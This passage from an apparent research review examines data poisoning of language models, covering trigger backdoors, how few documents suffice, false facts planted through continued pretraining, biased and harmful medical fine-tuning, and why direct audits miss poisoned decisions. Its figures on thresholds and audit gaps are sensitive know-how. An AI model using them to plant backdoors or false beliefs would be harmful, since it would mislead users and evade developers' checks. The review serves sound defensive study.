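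The researchers used the gibberish attack. Every poisoned document began with an ordinary passage of up to 1,000 characters, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To measure success, the researchers compared the perplexity of the text that a model wrote with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict. A perplexity of 100 means that prediction is no better than a guess among 100 equally likely tokens. The researchers counted a rise of 50 after the trigger as a successful attack.

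With 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, and with 100 documents the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack was not clearly more effective where the poisoned share was larger. The poison also took effect at similar points in training across model sizes, especially with 500 documents.

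Souly and colleagues suggest, as a partial explanation, that more clean text dilutes the poison but larger models also need fewer examples to learn, so the two effects could roughly cancel. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that ran the study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, concludes in its statement *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* that such attacks may be more feasible than people had believed.

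Measured in tokens, the results agree more closely with the earlier gibberish experiment than the shares and counts suggest. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect at 0.001% of 100 billion tokens, or one million tokens, and above. The next lower dose was 100,000 tokens. In Souly and colleagues' runs, the attack failed at about 168,000 tokens and succeeded at 420,000. The threshold therefore lies between 100,000 and a million tokens in both experiments, although Zhang and colleagues measured the effect after chatbot training and Souly and colleagues measured it before.

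The number of poisoned samples also mattered most for a trigger that switches a model's output from English to German. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued its pretraining with poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. Whatever the rate, the attack worked about equally well in runs that had gone through the same number of poisoned samples. It needed more samples when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of texts that a training program processes before it updates the weights. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned text. False pages scattered over the web would rarely fall into one batch, so this exception would rarely matter in realistic cases.

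However, the effect of several thousand consistent documents seen at one point in training may not last. When the researchers continued training on clean data alone for at least 1,700 more updates, the language switch slowly became less reliable. They did not test whether any of their attacks would survive the full training of a commercial chatbot.

Zhang and colleagues suggested planting harmless poisons in real training runs to learn more about this, and developers of open models have since done so. *Gaperon* (2025) describes sequences of three Latin words that switch English text to French or German. The triggers had a high success rate even though each poisoned sample occurred only once among trillions of training tokens. *Apertus* (2025) describes 50 benign conversations, each included twice in the pretraining data to test whether the behavior survives later training. The corpus also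 contains 15 documents about each of 100 fictional events, which models can learn about without competition from true accounts.

### Why 250 documents may not be enough for a false belief

The main reason not to apply the figure of 250 to false beliefs is that a real falsehood usually competes with true statements in the training data. The trigger in the gibberish attack is a string that practically never occurs in ordinary text, so close to 100% of the documents containing it are poisoned, whatever the size of the corpus. Additional clean text contains no examples of the trigger followed by a sensible continuation, whereas additional clean text about vaccines or mountains contains more true statements about them.

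The difference can be large. Suppose an attacker plants 250 false documents about a fact, true documents about it appear at a steady rate as the corpus grows, and all the documents are otherwise alike. The table shows the local share of the false documents in corpora of 12 billion and 260 billion tokens, the standard amounts of training data for Souly and colleagues' smallest and largest models.

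| True documents per billion tokens | False share at 12 billion tokens | False share at 260 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 90.6% |
| 10 | 67.6% | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | 2.0% | 0.1% |

A model that matched these frequencies would give the false answer about the most obscure fact whichever corpus it was trained on. It would get the fact with ten true documents per billion tokens wrong if trained on the small corpus and right if trained on the large one. For the well-known fact, the 250 false documents would be far from a majority in either corpus. The larger model might need fewer examples to learn the falsehood, but it would also need fewer to learn the truth.

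Souly and colleagues' result therefore does not show that 250 documents can implant a false belief when many other documents state the truth. They say they tested only a narrow subset of attacks, and they leave open whether more complex behavior requires more data. But their finding does rule out assuming that a false claim is harmless just because it makes up a negligible percentage of the corpus. A model probably adopts a false belief only if there are enough documents for it to learn the claim at all, and if those documents make up a large enough share of the texts on the question.

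This also makes Alber and colleagues' estimate for LLaMA 2 more plausible. If the larger corpus has the same mix of subjects, it contains 20 times as many accurate texts about vaccines. An attacker would then need 20 times as many false articles to make up the same share of the vaccine texts, which matches their figure of 40,000. A fixed number of false articles would be enough only if the number of accurate texts stayed the same.

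An experiment could test this by keeping the number of false documents constant and adding clean text, on unrelated subjects in some runs and on the same question in others. The unrelated text should make little difference, while true text on the same question should steadily weaken the false answer. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data, but no true statements competed with their trigger. Zhang and colleagues used false comparisons that did have some competition, but they tested only one amount of false data.

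### A scaling law for overall damage

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, come back to the poisoning rate with a different question. They want to know how fast a model's general command of clean text declines as the rate goes up. In their experiments, the decline roughly followed a power law:

Δ(*ε*) = *P*poisoned(*ε*) / *P*clean − 1 ≈ *C* *ε*^*a*.

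Here *ε* is the poisoned share of all training tokens. *P*poisoned and *P*clean are the perplexities of the poisoned model and a matched clean model on the same clean text, so Δ is the relative increase in perplexity. The factor *C* scales the damage, and the exponent *a* determines how quickly the damage changes with *ε*. Reducing *ε* to a tenth of its value reduces the damage to a hundredth if *a* is 2, a tenth if *a* is 1, and about 32% if *a* is 0.5.

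If small amounts of poison changed the model smoothly, we would expect an exponent of 2. The best weights for clean text minimize the loss on that text, so the slope there is zero and the loss nearby rises with the square of the distance from them. A little poison moves the weights a distance proportional to *ε*, so the loss rises in proportion to *ε*². Halder and colleagues prove that, under such smooth conditions, the exponent has to be a whole number. The exponents they fitted to their language models were not whole numbers, so they looked for a less smooth mechanism.

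They found one in a simplified learning problem that they could solve exactly. Each training example carries information about one of many unknown quantities, and a few rare examples carry far more than the rest. The probability that an example's strength exceeds *t* is *t*^(−*q*), so extreme examples are more common when *q* is smaller. The learning procedure clips every example at some level *τ*. A higher *τ* preserves more of the information in the rare clean examples but also lets each poisoned example do more harm.

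When there are only a few examples per unknown quantity, the damage is approximately

*K* *τ*^(−*q*) + *L* *ε* *τ*²,

where *K* and *L* are constants. The first term is the clean information lost to clipping and the second is the harm done by the poison. The sum is smallest when *τ* is proportional to *ε*^(−1/(*q*+2)), and the damage is then proportional to *ε*^(*q*/(*q*+2)). When examples are plentiful, the same trade-off makes it proportional to *ε*^(2−2/*q*). For *q* = 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1. Cutting the poison to a hundredth would leave 10% of the damage if examples were scarce, but only 1% if they were plentiful. Simulations of the simplified problem matched both predictions.

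The explanation for the difference is similar to the argument about local share. When only a few clean examples bear on an unknown quantity, a single poisoned example can dominate the estimate of it. Reducing the poison then means that fewer estimates are affected, but those are still badly wrong. When clean examples are plentiful, every estimate is exposed to a little poison, but the clean examples outweigh it. Obscure facts loosely correspond to the scarce case and well-known facts to the plentiful one, though this is only an analogy because the simplified problem contains no facts or documents.

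The tests on actual language models have less to do with false beliefs. Halder and colleagues trained models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on web text with added dialogues, in which the user's message contained a trigger and the assistant replied with either gibberish or a French translation of an English text. The exponent and the factor *C* both changed with the size of the model and the stage of training, so no single pair of values applies elsewhere. The researchers also state that the link between their solvable problem and real pretraining rests on assumptions they have not yet established.

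Even if this law were reliable, it would be little help in predicting one wrong answer, because Δ is an average over all clean text. Suppose a falsehood affects one token in 10,000 of the test text and raises the loss on that token by 2, which cuts the probability of the right word to about a seventh of what it was. The average loss would rise by 0.0002, and Δ would be 0.02%.

### Which results can be compared

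| Study | Kind of poison | Rate or count | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alber and colleagues | Vaccine misinformation, no trigger | 0.001% of 100 billion tokens; 2,000 articles | Harmful content up 4.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, comparisons | False facts and product preferences, no trigger | 0.1% of 100 billion tokens | Planted answers favored more often than in clean models, after chatbot training |
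| Zhang and colleagues, gibberish | Gibberish after a trigger | 0.001% of 100 billion tokens | Gibberish after the trigger, even after chatbot training |
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish | Gibberish after a trigger | 250 documents; 0.00016% to 0.0035% of tokens in the standard runs | Perplexity up by more than 200 after the trigger; no success with 100 documents |
| Souly and colleagues, language | Switch to German after a trigger | 0.1% to 5% of the data in continued pretraining | Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples |
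| Halder and colleagues | Gibberish or French after a trigger | A range of rates | Perplexity on clean text rose roughly as a power of the rate |

The amounts of poison are easiest to compare between the gibberish results of Zhang and colleagues and Souly and colleagues, because the attacks are nearly the same. Only Alber and colleagues' attack and Zhang and colleagues' comparisons planted claims that an ordinary question could bring out. Both used 100 billion tokens of training data, so their amounts of poison are also comparable, but their effects aren't, because Alber and colleagues measured harmful content and Zhang and colleagues measured which of two sentences was more probable. Zhang and colleagues also spread their poison over 100 separate claims and never tried a smaller amount, so these two rows don't show that false comparisons need 100 times as much poison as vaccine misinformation.

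## Further training on false statements: how a known fact is replaced

A model that has finished pretraining gives "Paris" a high probability as the capital of France. Continued pretraining or fine-tuning may then include text that contradicts this fact. Training on that text makes the contradictory answer more probable, and unless the new data also states the old fact, nothing raises the probability of "Paris" again.

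*Layer of Truth* follows this process in detail. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models (0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters) on statements about stable facts, such as the fastest animal, the year the First World War ended and the atomic number of gold. For each fact, GPT-5 generated a plausible wrong answer (here the tiger, 1922 and 78), which the researchers checked by hand. All the false statements about a given fact used the same wrong answer, so the data was consistently biased.

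The researchers presented each fact in several styles, including encyclopedia entries, news reports and forum posts. Their collection covers 212 entities, but they trained the models on only 52 to save computing time. Some of the texts meant to be false are arguably true. For the question of which rubber object hockey players hit back and forth, the planted answer is "ball" instead of "puck", but two of the sample texts describe street hockey, which people often play with a ball.

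### Measuring the preference between two answers

To measure what a model favors, the researchers compare the probabilities of the true answer *y*⁺ and the false answer *y*⁻ after a question *x*:

ΔLL = log *p*(*y*⁺ | *x*) − log *p*(*y*⁻ | *x*).

If a model gives Paris a probability of 0.8 and Marseille 0.1, ΔLL is log 8, or about 2.1. If further training changes these to 0.2 and 0.6, ΔLL is about −1.1, so the model now favors the false answer. ΔLL ignores all other answers, so the researchers also had the models write answers and sorted these into correct, false and ambiguous (matching neither candidate).

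A simplified calculation shows what to expect. Suppose a model considers only these two answers, gives the true one probability *p*, and can adjust the score of each answer directly. Training on one false statement then lowers ΔLL by 2*ηp*, where *η* is the size of the training step, and training on one true statement raises it by 2*η*(1 − *p*). If a fraction *f* of the statements is false, the average change per statement is

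(1 − *f*) · 2*η*(1 − *p*) − *f* · 2*ηp* = 2*η*(1 − *f* − *p*).

The change is zero when *p* = 1 − *f*, so the model ends up matching the frequency of true statements in the new data alone. The model's earlier confidence affects how far *p* moves but not where it stops. If a tenth of the statements are false, a model that was 99% sure of Paris should fall only to 90%. If all of them are false, the true answer keeps losing probability as long as training continues. This is only a rough guide, because real training changes weights that many facts share.

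### How much of the update was false

| False share of the update | False answers, across the four models |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% and 100% | Over 55%, with a peak of about 64% in the 7-billion-parameter model |

The share of ambiguous answers mostly stayed between 25% and 35%, so the false answers mainly replaced correct ones. If the training had made the model less certain about the facts, ambiguous answers should have become more common.

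According to the paper's abstract, poisoning of 50–100% flipped more than 55% of responses. The detailed results match this at 90% and 100% poisoning, but at 50% the share of flipped responses is only about half that.

The results roughly agree with frequency matching if we leave out the ambiguous answers. With 10% false data, the 3-billion-parameter model gave 64% correct answers and 8% false ones, so about 11% of its clear answers were false. With 50% false data, that share was between 36% and 51%, depending on how many answers were ambiguous. The models' existing knowledge seems to have given the true answers little lasting advantage.

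These percentages are shares of a narrow update, not of all the training data. The update ran for 12,000 steps of at most 1,024 tokens, or about 12 million tokens. That is about 0.001% of a trillion-token pretraining corpus, but over 200,000 tokens for each of the 52 entities, far more than an ordinary update is likely to contain about the capital of France. The experiment shows that concentrated repetition can replace a known fact, but not what would happen if a few false pages appeared in a large and varied update.

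### Sudden flips

The models' preferences stayed much the same over many checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and then shifted quickly toward the false answers. When all the data was false, a visible shift appeared after about 1,000 steps. The researchers put this at roughly 100,000 tokens, although full batches of 1,024 tokens would make it about a million.

They suggest that a false association stays latent until exposure passes a critical threshold. A simpler explanation could account for at least part of the pattern. In the calculation above, ΔLL falls at a nearly constant rate while the model is confident of the truth, but the preferred answer changes only when ΔLL crosses zero. A steady decline can therefore look like a long plateau followed by a sudden flip. A tester who monitors an update only by its answers might see no change until shortly before they become wrong,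 while measuring ΔLL could reveal the decline earlier.

### Late layers and patching

The researchers also looked for where in the model the answer changes. The 3-billion-parameter model has 36 layers, and normally only the last one produces output. A technique called the logit lens applies the output step to an earlier layer to estimate which answer the model would give if it stopped there. It compares logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

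When at least half the data was false, the preference for the false answer appeared mainly in layers 25–36. In one example, the poisoned model favored "cheetah" over "tiger" as the fastest animal until about layer 28. By the last layer, "tiger" was 11.5 logits ahead, which made it about 100,000 times as probable. The layer varied by question, and the answer to one about zebras changed as early as layer 9.

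Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka suggest that the damage mainly affects how the model selects an answer, while much of its stored knowledge survives. But the average preference in the middle layers was close to zero, so they didn't clearly favor the truth either. When only 10% of the data was false, the model's preference for the correct answers was also clearest in the late layers. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou also saw competing answers gain probability in the last layers of GPT-2 XL. This method may only be able to detect an answer, true or false, in the late layers.

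In a further test, called activation patching, the researchers gave a clean and a poisoned checkpoint the same question, copied the clean checkpoint's internal state at one layer into the poisoned one, and let the poisoned one finish the calculation. They counted a question as rescued if the preference changed from false to true. According to the abstract, patching rescued up to 56.8% of the false preferences. It worked best in layers 29–36 of the 3-billion-parameter model, which is partly expected, since a state copied near the end already contains most of what the clean model was about to output. Patching helps researchers study the error but isn't a practical way to repair it, because anyone with a clean copy of the model could use that instead.

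The researchers also conclude that patching helped less with the strongest false preferences, but their own statistic seems to show the opposite. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the correlation between the original logit difference and the improvement from patching was −0.74. The strongest false preferences have the most negative differences, so a negative correlation means that they improved the most. Some may still have stayed false because their differences started so far below zero.

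### Which facts changed and what else changed with them

Concrete, common facts shifted the most in these experiments, while specialized or time-specific ones were more stable. The hockey question was among the worst-performing in seven of nine training setups. But the cheetah question, which is just as concrete, was among the most reliable in all nine, even though its answer flipped in the example above. The pattern is tentative because the experiments covered only 52 entities.

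This result can be consistent with the earlier argument that obscure facts are easier to corrupt, because the experiment gave common and obscure facts the same exposure to true and false statements. The common facts therefore lacked their usual advantage of appearing in many true texts. The Eiffel Tower's location might be easy to overwrite in a small update but very hard to corrupt in pretraining.

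A tester who tries only one wording or one language could miss that a fact has been replaced. At the first checkpoint where "ball" replaced "puck", "ball" appeared in the answers to five of ten question formats, while several other answers still described a hard rubber disc. When the researchers asked in Russian, the share of correct answers also fell, but more replies were ambiguous and fewer gave the planted answer.

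The poisoned models also produced fluent explanations for false answers. In one case, the explanation for helium having an atomic number of 4 was that it has four protons. The researchers take this as evidence that the falsehood had changed more than a surface association. The evidence is fairly weak, because they put the false answer in the prompt and asked for an explanation, and an unpoisoned model might also have produced one. After more training, the false answers remained but the explanations broke down into repeated phrases.

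Side effects on general tests are harder to attribute to the falsehoods. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.529 on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, before the update and averaged 0.367–0.408 afterwards. The researchers blame the false data, but their control, a model of the same size trained only on true statements, lost 0.15–0.17 by the later checkpoints, compared with 0.12–0.16 for the poisoned models. The falsehoods may therefore have added nothing to the decline. The 7-billion-parameter model lost more (0.21–0.27), but the control for this test had only 3 billion parameters. Tian and Rizoiu found the same problem with MMLU, where training on true statements caused most of the decline. Even injecting new facts into a model can cause hallucinations, according to *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024).

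Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, barely changed. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.242 before the update and between 0.236 and 0.255 after it, even when the share of false statements was high enough to make most of its answers about the tested facts wrong.

### Political bias from 25 examples

Fine-tuning usually uses far less text than continued pretraining, so a small number of biased examples can make up a noticeable share of the data. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) considers a company that fine-tunes a model to edit news and accidentally selects articles that lean to one side. The researchers generated questions about Joe Biden and had Claude 3 answer them as a Fox News personality might. They mixed 100 or fewer of these answers with ordinary passages from books to make datasets of 5,000 examples, then tested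 the fine-tuned models on 50 other questions about Biden.

The training data contained 25 to 100 biased examples, or 0.5% to 2% of the total. An automated judge scored each answer for bias. The scale, described in an earlier version of the study, *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), runs from −1, for a specific and persuasive answer in Biden's favor, to 1, for an equally persuasive one against him. After five passes through the data, GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored close to the maximum. GPT-3.5 Turbo also became significantly biased, and OpenAI's moderation system blocked the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini.

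These results concern opinion and tone, so they don't show that 25 examples can replace a known fact. The 0.5% poisoning rate is also somewhat misleading. Passages from books would rarely discuss Biden, so probably nearly all the fine-tuning text about him was hostile. The biased examples were also the only ones in question-and-answer form, so the models may have learned to answer other questions in the same hostile style. All the test questions were about Biden, so the results don't show whether the bias spread to other subjects.

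### Bad medical advice and matched controls

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, trained models to give harmful advice in three medical tasks. GPT-4 wrote two answers for each of 1,000 hospital patients, one under normal instructions and one under malicious ones. Under the malicious instructions, it argued against the COVID-19 vaccine, added ibuprofen and warfarin to every prescription, or ordered a long list of unnecessary scans. The researchers fine-tuned models on either the normal or the malicious answers and tested them on 200 other patients.

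| Model | Recommended the vaccine, normal → malicious training | Recommended a dangerous drug combination, normal → malicious training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% → 20.4% | 0.5% → 60.2% |
| GPT-4 | 99.5% → 2.5% | 1.0% → 77.1% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100% → 12.9% | 5.5% → 94.5% |
| Llama-2 70B | 86.6% → 2.5% | 1.0% → 80.6% |
| Llama-2 7B | 95.0% → 1.5% | 1.5% → 91.0% |

The models trained on normal answers serve as matched controls, which are necessary to measure the effect of the malicious answers. On the vaccine task, Llama-2 70B recommended the vaccine for 8.0% of patients before fine-tuning, 2.5% after malicious training, and 86.6% after normal training. The malicious answers therefore made a difference of 84 points relative to the control, though the rate fell only 5.5 points from where it was before fine-tuning.

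Yang and colleagues also varied the share of malicious answers in the fine-tuning data and found that higher shares consistently had more effect. The effect on recommendations for CT scans and X-rays stopped growing at around 75%, while the effects on vaccine and ultrasound recommendations kept growing. The researchers conclude that such an attack needs a substantial amount of poisoned data. *PoisonBench* (2024) reports a more regular pattern, a strong log-linear relationship between the share of poisoned data and the frequency of the planted behavior.

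A difference in local share is a likely reason that political bias took only 0.5% of the data while some medical advice kept getting worse beyond 75%. For every malicious answer, the medical mixtures also contained normal answers to the same question about other patients. The political data contained hardly anything to counter the hostile answers about Biden. The two percentages therefore don't show that political bias is easier to teach.

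The researchers then gave three standard medical tests to versions of GPT-4o that had trained entirely on normal or entirely on malicious answers.

| Task in fine-tuning | MedQA, normal → malicious | MedMCQA, normal → malicious | PubMedQA, normal → malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine advice | 81.9% → 78.9% | 73.6% → 69.9% | 64.3% → 62.3% |
| Prescriptions | 80.8% → 80.2% | 73.1% → 71.7% | 67.7% → 61.2% |
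| Diagnostic tests | 80.2% → 81.5% | 72.4% → 72.7% | 61.6% → 64.3% |

Yang and colleagues describe these scores as being on the same level. That description fits most of them, but two of the drops are larger than the random choice of questions would normally explain. The anti-vaccine model lost 3.7 points on MedMCQA, almost four times the standard error of the difference. The prescription model lost 6.5 points on PubMedQA, about three times the standard error. The second drop is less convincing because the three models trained on normal answers also differed by 6.1 points on that test.

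An operator would still have trouble recognizing from these scores that a model now recommends a vaccine for one in five patients instead of nearly all of them. A loss of three or four points could have many innocent causes.

### Are larger models more vulnerable?

Larger models might resist false statements because they have learned more facts, or they might absorb false statements faster because they need fewer examples to learn something new. Experimental results are mixed on which effect is stronger.

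An early study, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), found that larger models were more vulnerable to one attack and less vulnerable to another. Both attacks used ordinary phrases such as "James Bond" as triggers. In the first, 100 poisoned examples taught models to classify hostile texts as positive if they mentioned James Bond. A model with 3 billion parameters made this mistake more than twice as often as one with 770 million. The second attack was meant to make models perform worse on any task when the phrase appeared. The smallest model lost 36.9 points, and the largest, with 11 billion parameters, lost 25.0.

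The second attack is also relevant to consistent bias. Poisoned examples that always gave the trigger phrase as the answer lowered the models' scores by 39.3 points on average, compared with 20.0 points when the answers were random words. But the models often wrote a single character instead of the phrase, so they hadn't simply learned the repeated answer.

Bowen and colleagues considered these results inconclusive because Wan and colleagues tested only three sizes of one model and did no statistical analysis. They repeated their own experiment with 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. After five passes through the data, the political bias score rose by 0.040 for each unit of the logarithm of model size, with a standard error of 0.017. Assuming natural logarithms, this is a rise of about 0.15 from the smallest model to the largest, on a scale from −1 to 1.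 After one pass, the rise was 0.021 per unit and could easily have been chance.

The Gemma-2 family showed the opposite trend, with less bias in its larger models. The researchers don't know whether the larger models are unusually robust or the smaller ones unusually vulnerable. They fine-tuned the open models by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. They encourage others to check whether full fine-tuning gives the same result.

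Model size mattered less in the other two studies. Yang and colleagues found similar curves for Llama-2 7B and 70B as the share of malicious answers increased. In *Layer of Truth*, the four models' rates of false answers were within four points of each other at 10% false data and within six at 50%, although the largest model had the highest peak.

Some of the disagreement may come from ceiling effects, since a larger model can't do noticeably worse once an attack works nearly every time. Wan and colleagues saw no further increase between 3 and 11 billion parameters because the 3-billion-parameter model already misclassified almost everything. Differences in learning speed should be easier to see with a few dozen biased examples than with a thousand malicious answers.

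Competition from true statements could also explain part of it. Bowen and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that larger models are more vulnerable because they learn more from each example. If so, larger models should pick up a stronger bias when the new data contains almost nothing else on the subject, as in the Biden experiment. When true and false answers appear side by side, size should matter much less, because a larger model also learns the truth faster. This fits the small effect of size in the mixed updates, but the studies also differ in their models, training methods and measures, so the explanation remains a guess.

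## From a false answer to false summaries and wrong decisions

The training experiments described so far mostly tested for a planted falsehood by asking the model about it. But people also use models to write briefings and choose between options, where a fact can matter even if nobody asks about it. Tian and Rizoiu tested whether a model's direct answer predicts how it behaves in such tasks, first with a guessing game about capitals and then with Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20.

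### Matched training

For the game, Tian and Rizoiu trained each poisoned model and its matched control on nearly identical texts. The false statements about capitals appeared in the same positions and used the same sentence templates as the true ones, and both models had the same training schedule and random seed. Neither model's training data included the game.

Two copies trained on the same true statements can still disagree if their random seeds differ. To measure this, the researchers trained a second clean copy of the two smallest models and computed

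excess = *T*(*A*, *P*) − ½[*T*(*A*, *B*) + *T*(*B*, *A*)].

Here *A* and *B* are the clean copies, *P* is the poisoned one, and *T*(*X*, *Y*) is the share of games in which *X* leads to the right capital and *Y* to the injected one. If *P* differed from *A* only as much as another clean copy does, the excess would be about zero.

Further training can ruin a model's decisions even if every statement it is trained on is true, which is why controls matter here. In a separate run, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B trained on true statements answered all 12 factual questions correctly but responded to each of 768 decision prompts by repeating a passage from its training text.

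For the two smallest models, the training text contained 465 true statements about each of 11 target countries, plus 1,000 injected false ones. The false statements made up 68% of the statements about each country and about 35% of all training tokens, and the models favored the false capital in every direct comparison. With 500 false statements per country, the share of false statements about each country was 52%, and the models favored the false capital in 55% of comparisons. This roughly fits frequency matching, since the preferred answer in a test that only compares probabilities should change once the false statements outnumber the true ones.

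### How Guess the Capital works

A board shows eight city cards, which include the true capital of a country, the injected capital and six others. A simple program has to pick the true capital using only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" Each question names a different group of four cards. Each card has its own pattern of answers that would be correct if that city were the capital, and the program picks the card whose pattern differs least from the model's answers. The program's rule never changes, so on a given board its pick can change only if the model's answers change.

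The board below is a made-up example that follows the game's rules. A 1 means the question names the card. For instance, question 1 asks whether the capital of France is Paris, Lima, Tokyo or Ottawa.

| Card | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris (true) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Berlin (injected) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Madrid | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
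| Lima | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cairo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tokyo | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ottawa | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Oslo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any two patterns differ on exactly four questions. Paris and Berlin differ on questions 1, 2, 5 and 6, while questions 3, 4 and 7 have the same correct answer for both. The pick depends on how many of the model's answers follow the falsehood:

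| The model's answers | Pattern | Differences from Paris / Berlin / Madrid | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fit Paris | 1010101 | 0 / 4 / 4 | Paris |
| Q2 fits Berlin instead | 1110101 | 1 / 3 / 3 | Paris |
| Q1 and Q2 fit Berlin | 0110101 | 2 / 2 / 2 | Tie |
| Q1, Q2 and Q5 fit Berlin | 0110001 | 3 / 1 / 3 | Berlin |
| Q1 and Q2 fit Berlin, and Q7 is wrong | 0110100 | 3 / 3 / 1 | Madrid |

A single wrong answer never changes the program's pick. The program breaks ties by how strongly the model favored each answer. If the answers to questions 4 and 7 were the least certain in the tie above, the program would pick Madrid, even though no false statement linked Madrid to France.

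Tian and Rizoiu read each answer from the model's probabilities. For a group of cards *S*, let

*ℓ*(*S*) = log *p*("true") − log *p*("false")

when the question asks whether the capital is in *S*. The answer counts as yes if *ℓ*(*S*) is at least as large as *ℓ* for the other four cards. A model that leans toward "true" whatever the question does so for both groups, and the comparison cancels it out.

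### A large change in answers and a smaller one in decisions

The researchers tested eight openly available models with 1,000 false statements per target and five random seeds each.

| Model | Injected answer, direct questions | Injected card, clean → poisoned | Right card, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
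| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

On direct questions, the poisoned models favored the injected capital 95.8–100% of the time. In the game, they led the program to the injected card only 1.7–14.4 percentage points more often than their matched controls. Tian and Rizoiu call this difference between direct test results and decisions an "audit gap".

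The program's tolerance for errors explains only part of this gap, which already exists before the program picks anything. Qwen2.5-0.5B favored the injected capital every time when it compared the two capitals directly, and 94.5% of the time when it compared all eight candidates. But its answer to a single yes-or-no question that distinguished the two capitals was consistent with the injected one on only 42.4% of boards, compared with 27–29% for the clean copies.

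Some of the gap also comes from the scoring of the direct test, which a model fails if it favors Berlin even slightly. In a related series of runs with 1,000 false statements, the injected capital's share of the preference between the two answers averaged only 0.61 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.57 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Models that are close to undecided can therefore still have a 100% failure rate, and they would plausibly give mixed answers in the game.

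Accuracy in the game fell by 3.3–26.4 points relative to the controls. For several models, much of this drop came from picks of cards that were neither true nor injected. With Gemma-2-9B, correct picks fell by 26.4 points, but picks of the injected card rose by only 10.3. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, correct picks fell by 3.6 points and picks of the injected card rose by 4.0, so other wrong cards were not picked more often.

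The extra errors seem to have two causes. Qwen2.5-0.5B's accuracy fell from 68.7% to 54.7% on questions that separate the true and injected capitals, but rose slightly on the others. That fits the Madrid example, in which answers that partly follow the falsehood point to an unrelated city. In a separate run with 128 false statements per target, Gemma got worse on both kinds of question, which suggests that it had become worse at answering yes-or-no questions about these countries in general.

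### Correct answers with changed decisions

A model could pass the direct test on a fact and still make wrong decisions that depended on it. With 500 false statements per target, Qwen2.5-0.5B still favored the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which its pick changed from the true card to the injected one. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the cases that passed the direct test accounted for 12 of 18 such boards. Two clean copies differed in this way on an average of only 3 boards for the 0.5B model and 1.5 for the 1.5B model.

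The probabilities behind the answers show how this can happen. In the cases that Qwen2.5-0.5B passed after the poisoning, the true capital had originally led by 18.4 units of log probability per token, a ratio of about 100 million to one. After the poisoning, it led by only 0.15, or about 1.2 to one. In the cases that the model failed, the false capital led only slightly. The direct test therefore passed some cases and failed others even though the model's preferences were nearly identical.

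In this model, the excess of true-to-injected changes was 6.1 points for facts that passed and 6.6 for facts that failed. The 95% interval for the difference is −6.5 to 5.0 points, so a direct verdict might help predict the decision to a degree that the experiment was too small to detect.

A direct test can also give different results depending on the form of the answer. After 128 false statements per target, Llama-3.1-8B named the injected capital for six of 12 countries when asked for a city, but for 11 when asked for a factual sentence. Qwen2.5-1.5B gave a false city for 11 countries but wrote true sentences for all 12. In ten of Llama's 17 false responses to city questions, the true capital scored higher in the two-way comparison, so a tester who looked only at those scores would have missed these errors.

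### Why a learned falsehood may stay out of a decision

Tian and Rizoiu asked poisoned models for the currency used in a country's capital. A copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B that had learned "London" as the capital of France answered "Euro" when asked only for the currency. When told to name the capital first, it wrote "London" and then "Pound Sterling". Only four prompts, about two countries, passed all the researchers' checks. But across 231 unfiltered questions to three poisoned copies, the models gave the false capital's currency or continent 63 times when they named the capital first and only once when they didn't. A model may associate France directly with the euro, so it can answer without using the false capital.

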